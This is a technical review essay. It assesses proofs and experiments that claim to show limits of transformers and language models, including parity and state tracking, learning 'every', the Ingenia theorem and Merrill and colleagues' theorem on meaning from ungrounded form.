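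Gated DeltaNet succeeded on self-reference even without negative eigenvalues, which was unexpected because Grazzi and colleagues had proved that such networks cannot recognise parity. Their proof assumes exact multiplication, however, and the paper gives a counterexample that depends on rounding. The state holds two numbers, each a multiple of 1/25, and the network multiplies it by the matrix with rows (16, 12)/25 and (12, 9)/25 at each new symbol. Starting from (9, 8)/25, exact arithmetic gives (9.6, 7.2)/25, and further multiplications leave that unchanged. If the network rounds each product to the nearest 1/25 before adding, it gets (10, 7)/25, and the next step returns it to (9, 8)/25. The state therefore alternates between these two values, recording whether the number of symbols is odd or even. The example shows that rounding can let such a network recognise parity, but there is no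 evidence that the trained models use rounding this way.

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, two 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on ordinary text, did much worse. Both performed at chance on swaps at every length, even with the best of six wordings of the problem. The hybrid's recurrent layers could represent an exact solution, so in its case training must have failed to find one.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, Sol and Luna, did well on writing once and overwriting, but fell to chance on self-reference and swaps once the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. If the TC0 limit caused these failures, the models should have done better on self-reference than on swaps, because only swaps lie beyond TC0. Sensitivity fits the results better, since it is low on the two levels the models solved and high on the two they failed. The TC0 limit also applies only to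 a single pass, so it would not hold for models that wrote out reasoning before answering.

### "Faith and Fate" and multiplication

Two widely cited papers treat such failures as signs of a more basic limit. *Faith and Fate* (2023) reported the multiplication results that Quanta described. Dziri and colleagues represented each problem as a graph of elementary steps and found that models did better when similar parts of the graph had appeared in training. They concluded that transformers match familiar pieces of a computation instead of learning a general procedure.

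"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) argues that the chance of completing a computation correctly falls exponentially with its length if errors are independent and later steps cannot repair them. This is true, but it applies to any device that makes such errors, and it sets no minimum error rate. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64 products of single digits. With an error rate of 1% per product, all 64 are right 53% of the time, and with 0.1% they are all right 94% of the time. By lowering the error rate, better training can therefore let a model complete much longer computations reliably.

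The strongest reply to *Faith and Fate* is an experiment by Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024). They trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, to multiply with written steps, then removed the steps a few at a time as training continued. The final model multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps, whereas ordinary training failed beyond four digits. A small transformer can therefore represent multiplication at this length, and the earlier failures show that training on questions and answers alone does not find the solution. The experiment does not contradict Dziri and colleagues' description of what their models had learned, but it shows that this description does not establish limits on what transformers can do.

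### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, used four puzzles, including the Towers of Hanoi, to test models that write out their reasoning. The team increased the size of each puzzle step by step, and accuracy dropped to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left, and giving them the solution procedure did not help much. The team took these results as evidence of a basic barrier to general reasoning.

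Alex Lawsen replied within days in a comment known as *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He objected that long solutions to the Towers of Hanoi exceed the models' output limit, and that some outputs included a note that the list of moves was being cut short. When he asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, the models he tried wrote one. He also pointed out that the test marked models wrong for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, which have no solution.

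The objection about the river crossing is decisive for those instances. The objection about output limits is only partly right. At roughly ten tokens per move, 13 discs need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed in Apple's tests. But ten discs need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing there. Accumulating errors could explain much of this failure, since the solution has 1,023 moves and a single mistake spoils it, but they do not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles became harder.

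The theorems about transformers don't explain why these models collapse at ten discs in the Towers of Hanoi. Each move in the puzzle follows from its number in the sequence. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and the two final zeros mean that the third-smallest disc moves. Each disc also always travels round the three pegs in the same direction. A model that writes down its moves one by one needs only a simple rule for each, so the collapse reflects what these models had learned to do rather than a proved limit.

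The StateBench results for the models of September 2026 come from different tasks but show a similar pattern. The models now perform reliably on inputs of thousands of tokens, but they still become unreliable well before they run out of context.

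## Proofs that quantifiers or human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data

The failures in the previous section do not show whether better training would fix them. Two groups of researchers claim to have proved that some targets can never be learned from data, however good the training. One proof is about the word "every" and the other is about human behaviour as a whole. Both depend on what the learner is allowed to assume before it sees any data.

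### Identification in the limit

E. Mark Gold set up the classic framework for such questions in 1967. A learner receives strings from an unknown formal language, one at a time, and guesses the language after each string. It identifies the language "in the limit" if its guess is right and never changes from some point on. The learner doesn't have to know when it has reached that point.

Gold proved that if a class contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner can identify every language in the class from example strings alone. For example, the infinite language might contain "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. We repeat "a" until the learner guesses that the language contains only that string, which it must eventually do because that language is in the class. Then we add "aa" and repeat both strings until it guesses the language with just those two, then add "aaa",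 and so on. The learner eventually sees every string of the infinite language but keeps guessing finite languages, so it never settles on the right one. A learner that never considered finite languages could avoid this problem.

The learner does much better if the examples also include strings outside the language, labelled as such. It can then go through a list of hypotheses and always guess the first one that fits all the examples so far. If the correct hypothesis is seventh on the list, each of the six before it is wrong about some string, and the learner drops it once that string has appeared. Once all six are gone, the learner guesses the seventh and never changes its guess.

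Language models train mostly on strings that people wrote, which resembles the harder case of learning without negative examples. But text also shows how often strings occur, and Horning proved in 1969 that these frequencies can make up for the missing negative examples when the learner's hypotheses are probabilistic grammars.

### "Every" as a set of infinite strings

In *Limits for learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) argue that language models cannot learn "every". They describe a world by a string of sentences such as "a₁ is blue" and "a₂ is not blue". A string of n sentences describes a world with n objects, and an infinite string describes one with infinitely many. To learn the word, a model has to learn which strings make "every object is blue" true. Finite strings are not enough, because in a world with three objects the sentence means no more than "a₁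 is blue and a₂ is blue and a₃ is blue".

The Borel hierarchy ranks sets of infinite strings by how they can be built from simple sets. For its first levels, this comes down to what we can find out by reading a finite part of a string:

| Class | What a finite beginning can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | Whether the string belongs or not | The first three objects are blue |
| Σ₁ | Only that it belongs | Some object is not blue |
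| Π₁ | Only that it does not belong | Every object is blue |
| Π₂ | In general, neither | Infinitely many objects are blue |

According to the main theorem, a language model can learn some sets in Δ₁ but nothing above it. This would rule out learning "every", "some", "always", "never" and "if". Asher and colleagues place the coherence of a conversation even higher, in Π₂, and conclude that a language model cannot fully master conversation either. For finite worlds, they derive a limit for each model, a number of objects beyond which it cannot learn "every".

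### The probability of a string and the probability of an answer

These conclusions depend on an unusual definition of learning. A model "effectively learns" a set if, after a finite amount of training, every string in the set has a probability above some fixed threshold and no other string does. The threshold must also be higher than the probability that any string in the set had before training.

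One version of the proof assumes that a string's probability falls as the string gets longer and eventually drops below any threshold, because a language model multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens. On this assumption, the probability of a long enough list of blue objects falls below the threshold, so the model has not learned "every".

But a model can judge a list correctly even if it gives the list a low probability. If a model gives each of 50 blue objects a probability of 0.9, the whole list has a probability of about 0.005, which measures how well the model could have guessed the list in advance. After reading the list, the same model can still answer "yes" to "Is everything blue?" with a probability of 0.99.

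A threshold that fell with length would also solve the problem. If blue and not blue were equally likely before training, this list had a probability of 1/2⁵⁰, so training has made it almost six trillion times as likely, yet it is still below the fixed threshold.

The definition also excludes sets that the theorem counts as learnable. The probabilities of different strings add up to at most 1, so fewer than 100 strings can have a probability above a threshold of 0.01. But infinitely many infinite strings begin with a blue object, so under this definition no model can learn even "the first object is blue", which is in Δ₁.

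The assumption about falling probabilities is doubtful too. Asher and colleagues point out that a product of probabilities keeps decreasing, but it does not have to approach zero. If the model gives the first blue object a probability of 3/4, the second 8/9, the third 15/16 and so on, the product never falls below 1/2. The definition also concerns the probability of a string given the hypothesis. If every object is blue and the list names the objects in a fixed order, only one list of each length is possible. A learner that understood "every" would therefore give that list a probability of 1, but the assumption rules out such a learner from the start.

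### A prior that favours no hypothesis

The other version of the proof assumes that the model starts with a maximum-entropy prior, meaning that before seeing any data it spreads probability as evenly as possible across the hypotheses. Even after the model has learned the right answers for lists of up to n objects, it gives equal probability to all the ways of extending them to longer lists, and nothing in its training favours the extension that corresponds to "every".

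This is true, but a learner with such a prior can't generalise about anything. With three objects there are eight possible lists, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight lists "yes" or "no". Suppose the learner gives all 256 labellings the same weight and then sees the correct labels for seven lists. Two labellings are left, one with "yes" for the last list and one with "no", so the learner can only guess. It would also have to guess if the rule were "the first object is blue", so the difficulty has nothing to do with quantifiers or language models.

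This result does not apply to the theorem's Δ₁ case because the positive half of the theorem restricts the learner's hypotheses to Δ₁ sets determined by short beginnings. This restriction is an inductive bias that helps the learner, and the negative half includes no comparable bias.

A learner needs only a modest bias to learn "every". Asher and colleagues mention rival hypotheses of the form "the first 2ᵏ objects are blue". Suppose a learner gives "every" a weight of 1/2, and gives "the first one", "the first two", "the first four" and so on weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If a list of 40 objects is labelled "no" and only the last object is not blue, it refutes the first six rivals, up to "the first 32". The remaining rivals have a combined weight of 1/128, so the probability of "every" rises to 64/65, or about 98%. The learner could also exclude all these rivals by assuming that a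 quantifier's meaning does not depend on the order of the objects.

Real transformers do not start with a uniform prior over functions either. Hahn and Rofin found that training favours functions with low average sensitivity. For ten objects, the average sensitivity of "every object is blue" is about 0.02, compared with 10 for parity. This does not prove that a transformer will learn "every", but the bias favours it.

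Asher and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they do not know what happens under other assumptions about learning and have not studied ways of restricting the hypotheses. They still call their assumptions "rather mild", but an assumption that prevents every learner from generalising is not mild. Their practical advice, to build more knowledge of linguistic structure into models, is more reasonable and does not depend on the theorem.

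### Checking for a counterexample

A program with one bit of memory can check whether every object in a list is blue, however long the list is. It starts with "yes", switches to "no" at the first object that is not blue, and never switches back. This is the all-ones task from the previous section, which pretrained models solved reliably.

Asher and colleagues would not accept this as knowledge of "every", because checking finitely many objects cannot establish that infinitely many are blue. But people cannot inspect an infinite list either, and they can still reason with the word. They infer from "every screw is tight" that this screw is tight, and they reject the sentence if they find a loose one.

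In formal semantics, one sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible world where the first is true. The argument about entailment is that a model that cannot learn "every" over infinite domains cannot grasp a relation defined over infinitely many worlds. However, Gödel proved around 1930 that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every", "some", "and" and "not", every entailment has a finite proof from a fixed set of rules. A learner can therefore reason correctly about infinitely many worlds with finitely many rules, without examining the worlds themselves.

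The experiments that accompany the proof provide little evidence for or against it. The team fine-tuned BERT-large (2018) and RoBERTa-large (2019) to answer questions, then gave them descriptions such as "The car is blue. The house is red." BERT accepted all five true claims of the kind "everything is blue", but also all five false ones, even though each description had only two objects. RoBERTa judged all nine true claims correctly but only 4 of the 53 false ones.

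The theorem doesn't predict failure at two objects or the kind of error the models made. In the proof based on string probabilities, long, entirely blue lists fall below the model's threshold, so it should wrongly reject true cases, but BERT and RoBERTa wrongly accepted false ones. An early version of ChatGPT did the same with a shirt whose pictures were all blue except for some hearts of unstated colour, although Asher and colleagues describe their tests of that model as anecdotal.

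### Plus and quus

A different argument for the same conclusion comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 reading of Wittgenstein. Suppose you have only added numbers below 57, and someone asks for 68 + 57. Kripke defines a function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, so Kripke asks what makes 125 the right answer rather than 5.

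Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply this to language models, with the training data corresponding to your past answers. They note that a universal claim is learnable in the limit with one change of mind. The one-bit check is an example, since it changes its answer at most once. But the check decides whether the sentence is true while assuming that its words keep the same meaning as the list grows, and Kripke's sceptic asks what justifies that assumption.

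That distinction is a good one, but Gold's framework also applies to the meaning of "every". Given labelled lists and a set of hypotheses that includes "every", a learner can eventually settle on the right one. Barman and colleagues reply with a result that one change of mind is not enough if the learner considers different unseen cases about equally likely, which again describes a learner without a useful prior.

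Kripke's argument is about justification. Even if past examples don't justify choosing plus over quus, it doesn't follow that a learner will choose quus. Kripke had people in mind, and most people answer 125. Barman and colleagues go further and conclude that we should not expect models to learn rules from finite use. That is an empirical prediction, so it needs evidence about the biases of actual models. Testing models on more cases can't answer the sceptic, because any finite set of test results also fits some function like quus.

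In the paper's experiments, after ordinary training on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, the small model Qwen3-0.6B got 76% right within that range and none right at 21 or 22 digits. With extra information about which column each digit belongs to, it got 73% right at 21 or 22 digits and 34% at 23 or 24. The column information doesn't include a procedure for carrying. Barman and colleagues conclude that the inductive bias mostly determines how the model generalises, which is also the best explanation of why their sceptical argument doesn't settle what a model will learn.

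Further experiments tested whether models can apply rules they already have. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, wrote a correct general formula for 191 of 214 word problems. It applied the formula correctly in 181 of those 191 problems with ordinary numbers, but in only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits. Llama-3.1-70B was given the one-bit checking procedure in its prompt, and its accuracy still collapsed on long lists. The models applied these rules unreliably, but that does not show that they lack the rules.

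In a third test, the models had to add two numbers by a stated procedure and write down every intermediate state. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B gave the correct sum in 90 of 100 cases but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of them. It evidently had some other way of finding the answer, which may have been another rule that works, so a correct answer here is weak evidence that the model followed the stated procedure.

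### Learning human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much broader claim. They argue that learning to behave like a human from examples of human behaviour is computationally intractable, which means that the resources required grow beyond any feasible amount as the situations become more complex.

The proof concerns an imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and access to any learning method that exists or ever will. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with a possible human behaviour. Situations are strings of n bits, and in each one some of the possible behaviours are appropriate. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most a given size that chooses an appropriate behaviour slightly more often than chance. If 4 of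 1,024 behaviours are appropriate, chance is about 0.4%, and at any fixed n a success rate of 1.4% might be enough. She may fail on most attempts, because her chance of finding such a program and the program's advantage over chance only have to stay above 1 divided by some power of n.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each string of n bits is labeled 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of size at most k predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. One of these is guaranteed to be true, and the task is to determine which. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which almost all theorists believe is impossible.

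Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour, and let the method learn a program of at most size k.
2. Test that program on new examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If it clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

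If a perfect program exists, the method will sometimes find one that does better than guessing. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 1,000 attempts all fail is about 0.004%. If no program of size k does better than guessing, the method can't find one. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists, and they call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

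From this they infer that AI systems built in the next few decades will at best be "decoys" that only look human-like, and that human-level AI is not inevitable. They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language and perception, and warn psychologists not to treat current systems as models of the mind. They still think that human thought may be a form of computation and that computer science can help explain it, but they object to the idea that we can explain the mind by building one.

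### The same proof applied to photographs

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that nothing in the mathematics is specific to humans. We could replace the situations with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and the behaviours with the photographs' labels. The same proof would then show that learning to classify these images is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

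Success on images of one size might not refute a claim of intractability, which concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the input. van Rooij and colleagues do argue that success in simple situations is compatible with their theorem. But Guerzhoy's second example, telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, is easy to learn for images of any size, and the proof would rule it out too.

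The error is that D changes meaning. In the informal description, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction, the learning method must handle data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a fast program can sample. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method learns from all such distributions. A fast method could still learn from human behaviour. Researchers have known since Leslie Valiant's work in the 1980s that some efficiently computable functions are hard to learn.

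The same mistake is easier to see in a puzzle where we set switches on or off to make a list of conditions true. No known method solves all such puzzles quickly, but a fast method exists when each condition mentions only two switches. The hardness of the general problem therefore does not show that a particular kind of puzzle is hard. Human behaviour is also a particular case, with a lot of structure. For example, chess moves follow the rules of chess, and sentences mostly follow grammar.

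van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they give Dr. Ingenia perfect data and ask for so little. But they also make her task harder, since her method has to work on distributions that have nothing to do with people. The result is therefore not a lower bound on learning from human data.

They further claim that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's standard of being slightly better than chance, which is a very poor measure of human-likeness. This is hard to believe. If the possible behaviours are replies of 100 letters, almost none of them are appropriate answers to a given question. A program that answers one question in a hundred sensibly is therefore already far above chance, and current language models do much better than that on ordinary questions.

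### What a repaired proof would need

A proof about human behaviour requires a mathematical definition of it. Guerzhoy points out that the requirement of fast sampling is far too weak, because it allows distributions full of strings that no person would produce. It also allows behaviours generated by cryptographic functions, which are designed to be unpredictable, and nobody has shown that such functions play a natural part in human behaviour.

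A defender could answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones, with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that the learning problem may be easier if the data include what people write down along the way. Parity, for example, became easier for transformers to learn when they were trained on intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the learner will fail, but so would another person. Many of the algorithms people follow also exist as computer code, which can appear in a model's training data.

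The theorem in its present form would fail even if part of human behaviour were unlearnable. If half of all situations called for unpredictable behaviour, a program that did well in the other half would still do far better than chance overall. A repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable part is important in itself.

A proof that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data would also have to account for inductive bias. No learning method is better than another when averaged over all possible problems, but some are much better on the problems that actually occur. Convolutional networks, for example, detect the same small patterns in every part of an image, which suits photographs. Children learn a great deal of human behaviour from limited experience, presumably because they too start with suitable biases. Nobody knows whether engineers will find biases good enough for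 human-level AI. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved this impossible.

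## The theorem on learning meaning from text alone

The impossibility proofs about "every" and about human behaviour depended on the learner having no useful assumptions. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) made a more careful argument about what text can teach. Their learner can be any program, not just a transformer.

### The octopus and the Java code

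The theorem grew out of an argument by Bender and Koller (2020) in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke. These intents concern something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Bender and Koller claim that no system can learn meaning if its training data contain nothing but form, and that we can know this without testing any.

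In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but in time it learns to predict B's replies very well, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk smoothly. When A explains how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that, but it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. When A is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

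Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" The blogger Gwern Branwen later got reasonable advice from GPT-3, according to Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). Michael gives neither result much weight, because Bender and Koller meant the story to show what information the octopus lacks, not to serve as a test.

Bender and Koller's second thought experiment is easier to make exact. A model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and is then asked to execute a program. Their point is that this seems unfair because the training data leave out what the programs do when they run. They compare it to training a model on English text and unlabelled photographs, then asking it how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

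But code on GitHub does contain some information about what programs do, as Christopher Potts and Julian Michael both objected in 2020. Programmers write unit tests, which check other code using assertions such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`. Programmers want their tests to pass, so most assertions are true. Michael points out that if a model has to continue the text `assertEquals(f(x), `, the best prediction is usually the value of f at x, so predicting the next token amounts to running f. Array indices also provide information, because they are nearly always whole numbers within the length of the array.

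Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from unit tests, but they say a human developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret the tests, which they count as partial grounding. Michael thinks the learner needs very little equipment, since it only has to notice that text after `assertEquals` follows a regular pattern. He worries instead that programmers choose which cases to test, so a learner may be unable to separate their habits from the behaviour of Java.

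Mathematics could address the remaining question of whether assertions would be enough for a perfect learner with an unlimited supply of them.

### Values, assertions and emulation

Merrill and colleagues give every expression a value, or "denotation", that may depend on its context, meaning the text before and after it. They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ. In a language of whole numbers and plus signs, the value of 2+6 is 8 when +4 follows it. A lone plus sign in that position is invalid, so they give it a special null value.

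A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. The arithmetic language is strongly transparent, but Python is not, because `x` is 2 in `x = 2; x + 6` and can have a different value in another program. Even a local variable inside a function breaks the condition, although the function's output still depends only on its inputs.

The assertion oracle takes two expressions and a context, and returns 1 if the expressions have the same value in that context and 0 if they don't. It doesn't reveal the values. Because its answers are always correct and the learner can ask about any pair of expressions in any context, it is meant to provide at least as much information as the assertions in a real corpus.

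To say when a learner has succeeded, Merrill and colleagues split it into two programs. The first, μ, receives a single expression without its context. It can query the oracle any finite number of times, and it then outputs a representation of the expression. The second, δ, receives two of these representations and a context, and has to decide whether the two expressions have the same value there. It cannot query the oracle. A class of languages is "emulatable" if one pair of programs works for every language L in the class, every context κ, and all expressions e and e′ that are valid in κ:

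⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ_L(e), μ_L(e′) | κ) = 1.

The subscript means that μ queries the oracle for L. Merrill and colleagues suggest thinking of μ's output as a language model's internal representation of the expression.

The definition covers classes of languages because a single known language poses no difficulty. If a program can compute the values of that language's expressions, we can build the program into δ, and μ only has to copy out the expression. With a class, the hard part is working out which language is the actual one.

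### A language in which assertions are enough

The first theorem is that the class of all strongly transparent languages is emulatable. The proof is a short program that goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries the oracle about each one until it finds a string with the same value as e. It then outputs that string's position in the order. The search always ends, because e itself is one of the strings.

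Suppose the alphabet consists of the digits 0 to 9 followed by the plus sign, and the empty string has position 0, so "0" has position 1 and "8" has position 9. For 2+6, the oracle returns 0 for the empty string and for each digit up to 7, then returns 1 for "8", so μ outputs 9. It also outputs 9 for 5+3, but 10 for 5+4. δ only has to compare these numbers to determine that 2+6 and 5+3 are equal and that 5+4 is different. The program makes all its queries without any surrounding text, and strong transparency guarantees that the results hold in every context where the expressions are valid.

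This is an impractically slow way to learn arithmetic, because a ten-character expression might need a query for each of the about 29 billion strings of up to ten characters over this alphabet. An appendix extends the result to other relations, such as entailment, if the learner has an oracle for that relation. The representation then has to store a table of results for every earlier string, so its size grows exponentially with the length of the expression. A later paper, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), looks for entailment in the probabilities of text instead.

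Even where emulation succeeds, it captures only which expressions have the same value. If every numeral stood for twice its usual value, the oracle would return the same results, and μ would still represent 2+6 by the number 9. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that if meaning is the relation between words and objects in the world, an ungrounded system "in a direct sense" cannot understand it. They dispute Bender and Koller's further claim that such a system cannot even emulate understanding.

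Perhaps not very much is missing after a successful emulation. Michael imagines an octopus that has worked out where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those terms mean. It then swims to the surface, and A shows it examples of the ends of each scale. It can now apply "lavender" correctly without ever having been shown anything lavender. Michael concludes that it had already partly learned the word under water.

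### A secret bound

The second theorem is the negative one that people cite. It uses a class of languages called LEQ, whose strings are small Python programs of this form:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Here n is a number written out in the program, and it varies between programs. M is a name with a fixed value m, and no program in the language gives that value. m can be any whole number from 0 up, or infinity, and each choice of m gives one language in the class. A second set of programs is identical except that the last line is `print(True)`.

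To emulate such a language, a learner must decide for every n whether `leq()` has the same value as `True`, which holds exactly when n is less than m. Suppose first that m is infinite. The program μ queries the oracle about these two expressions at, say, n = 3, 10 and 50, and each time the answer is that they have the same value. Then μ stops and outputs its two representations.

Now suppose that m is 51 instead. The numbers 3, 10 and 50 are all below 51, so the oracle returns the same results. Since μ is a fixed program, it makes the same queries as before, stops at the same point and outputs the same two representations. At n = 51, δ therefore receives exactly the same input in both cases and gives the same answer, but the correct answers are different:

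| n | Value of `leq()` if m = 51 | Value of `leq()` if m is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | True | True |
| 10 | True | True |
| 50 | True | True |
| 51 | False | True |
| 100 | False | True |

When m is infinite, μ makes only finitely many queries, so we can choose a finite m just above the largest n among them, and the argument holds. Queries of another kind, such as whether M equals 7, would not help even if the language allowed them. The answer to all of them is "no" when m is infinite, and also when m is finite but larger than every number the learner has tried.

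The learner fails because it lacks information, which has little to do with computing, although Merrill and colleagues write that the task conflicts with "the fundamental laws of computability". They note that the theorem still holds if δ is an arbitrary function that no program can compute. It also holds if μ is such a function, as long as μ makes only finitely many queries. Merrill and colleagues come closer to describing the missing information when they compare m to a cryptographic key, which makes everything easy for those who have it.

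### What the proof relies on

The argument about LEQ depends on allowing m to be infinite. If m must be finite, μ can test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the result changes. With m = 51, this happens at n = 51, so μ includes 51 in its representation, and δ can then answer correctly for every n. If m is infinite, the result never changes and the search never ends. The value of `leq()` still varies with the context when m is restricted to finite values, so a language can fail to be strongly transparent and still belong to an emulatable class.

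In a footnote, Merrill and colleagues give another example that doesn't need infinity. M is now a finite list of numbers, and the program tests whether n is in it. If the list is empty and μ has tested 3, 10 and 50, a list that contains only 51 would have produced the same results. In both classes there is a language that no finite number of queries can distinguish from all the others.

The learner must also commit itself after finitely many queries and then be right about every n, and the theorem rules out only learners held to this requirement. In LEQ, a learner that could revise its view would succeed by the standard of identification in the limit. It could assume that m is infinite, test larger and larger n, and correct itself when a test fails.

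The timing of the queries matters. If δ could make a single query after receiving the context, it would check whether `leq()` equals `True` at that n. Changing the notation so that `51 < M` is one expression, and likewise for every other number, has the same effect. Each of these expressions has a fixed value, so the language is strongly transparent and the first theorem applies, even if m may be infinite. The learner never determines m, because when it receives `51 < M`, it queries the oracle about that expression.

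In LEQ, the number 51 is part of the context, which the learner sees only after it has lost access to the oracle. The two theorems therefore differ largely in whether the learner can still make queries once it has seen the number. This also makes the positive theorem less reassuring, because a language model cannot query its corpus after training. It would have to infer the value of an unfamiliar expression from the assertions it has already seen, however transparent the language is.

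The proof also works only if n is unbounded. In another footnote, Merrill and colleagues show that binary search is enough if contexts have a maximum size. If n is at most one million, the learner first tests 500,000. If the result is True, m is larger than 500,000, so the learner tests 750,000 next, and so on. Twenty queries are enough to find m or to establish that it is above one million, in which case its exact value makes no difference. If n can have up to 1,000 digits, 3,322 queries are enough. Any large collection of code contains far more assertions than that, and few programs contain numbers that long.

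Finally, emulation requires the learner to be right in every context. Suppose a learner draws 1,000 values of n at random from those that occur in real programs, finds that `leq()` is True for all of them and guesses that m is infinite. If `leq()` were False for at least 0.5% of such values, the learner would have less than a 0.7% chance of seeing only True. The guess may be wrong, but it will rarely lead to an error in practice. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that people count as competent speakers even though they make mistakes, and they suggest an approximate version of emulation as future work. Such a version would remove the impossibility in this example.

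### Would running the programs help?

The theorem's title refers to "ungrounded form", so we would expect a grounded learner to do better. The obvious grounded learner here is one that can run the programs, since Bender and Koller hold that the Java code leaves out what happens when a program runs.

But running a LEQ program prints `True` or `False`, which is the same information the oracle gives when the learner compares `leq()` with `True`. An agent that runs the programs for 3, 10 and 50 and sees `True` each time can't tell a bound of 51 from an infinite one either. The proof applies unchanged to the agent if it can run only finitely many programs before it learns which n matters. Similarly, an engineer who drives lorries of 3, 10 and 50 tonnes across a bridge can see and touch the real bridge, but these tests alone don't tell her whether it will carry 51 tonnes.

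The LEQ languages contain no command that prints M and no comment saying that M is infinite, so both kinds of learner have to rely on individual comparisons. An agent with access to the computer could go beyond these languages, print M and read the word "infinity" on the screen. But if the code could include a comment that says "M is infinite", a learner with only the text could find out the same thing.

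It could also run the program after n arrives, and would then answer correctly. A text-only learner would also answer correctly if, at that point, it could still query the oracle or a user who answers questions.

The second theorem is therefore about induction, the step from finitely many cases to all of them. It is closer to the sceptical puzzle about plus and quus than to the octopus thought experiment, where the problem is that the octopus has never seen a coconut. Grounding may still matter for meaning, but anyone who thinks it does needs another argument, because a grounded learner has no advantage in this proof.

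### From a corpus to an oracle

Merrill and colleagues connect their learner to language models by assuming that the frequencies of strings in a large enough corpus carry enough information to stand in for the oracle. They expect true assertions to be more common than false ones in code, and to some extent in ordinary language, where speakers generally try to say what is true. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" is the English counterpart of an assertion that two Python variables refer to the same object.

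But frequency is often a poor guide to truth. People mention what is surprising more than what is obvious, so "pigs fly" may well be more common than "pigs walk", to use one of Michael's examples. Programmers write assertions only about the cases they think of. The oracle is deliberately much better than the assertions in a real corpus, so a learner that fails with the oracle must also fail with the scattered and sometimes mistaken assertions people write.

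That inference is sound only if the text contains nothing useful besides assertions, and this assumption is the weakest part of the argument when applied to real code. In an ordinary Python program, something has to give M a value before the comparison, or the program stops with an error. The value is usually a few lines further up or in another file, and a comment often explains it. Documentation also contains general statements about a language that no list of individual comparisons would include. Merrill and colleagues recognise that text may carry other kinds of information and propose to represent them as additional oracles, but they do not analyse any. Their theorem limits what can be learned from assertions, and whether it also limits what can be learned from text depends on what else the text contains.

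Some values are missing from the text, such as a password or the lamp's starting position in the light-switch example, and people who read the text cannot recover them either.

### English and possible worlds

Merrill and colleagues state that they "do not prove anything about natural languages", but they also write that a similar result "likely extends" to natural language understanding. They add that the extra complexity of natural language should, if anything, make it harder to understand than code.

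The paper also sketches an English version of LEQ. One text is "There is a number. Fifty-one is less than it", with other numbers in place of fifty-one, and the other is "There is a number. Zero equals one." The learner has to decide whether the two final sentences are true in the same contexts. "Zero equals one" is always false, whereas the Python version uses `True`, so the yes and no answers are swapped. As before, a learner that doesn't know the secret number will get at least one of these comparisons wrong.

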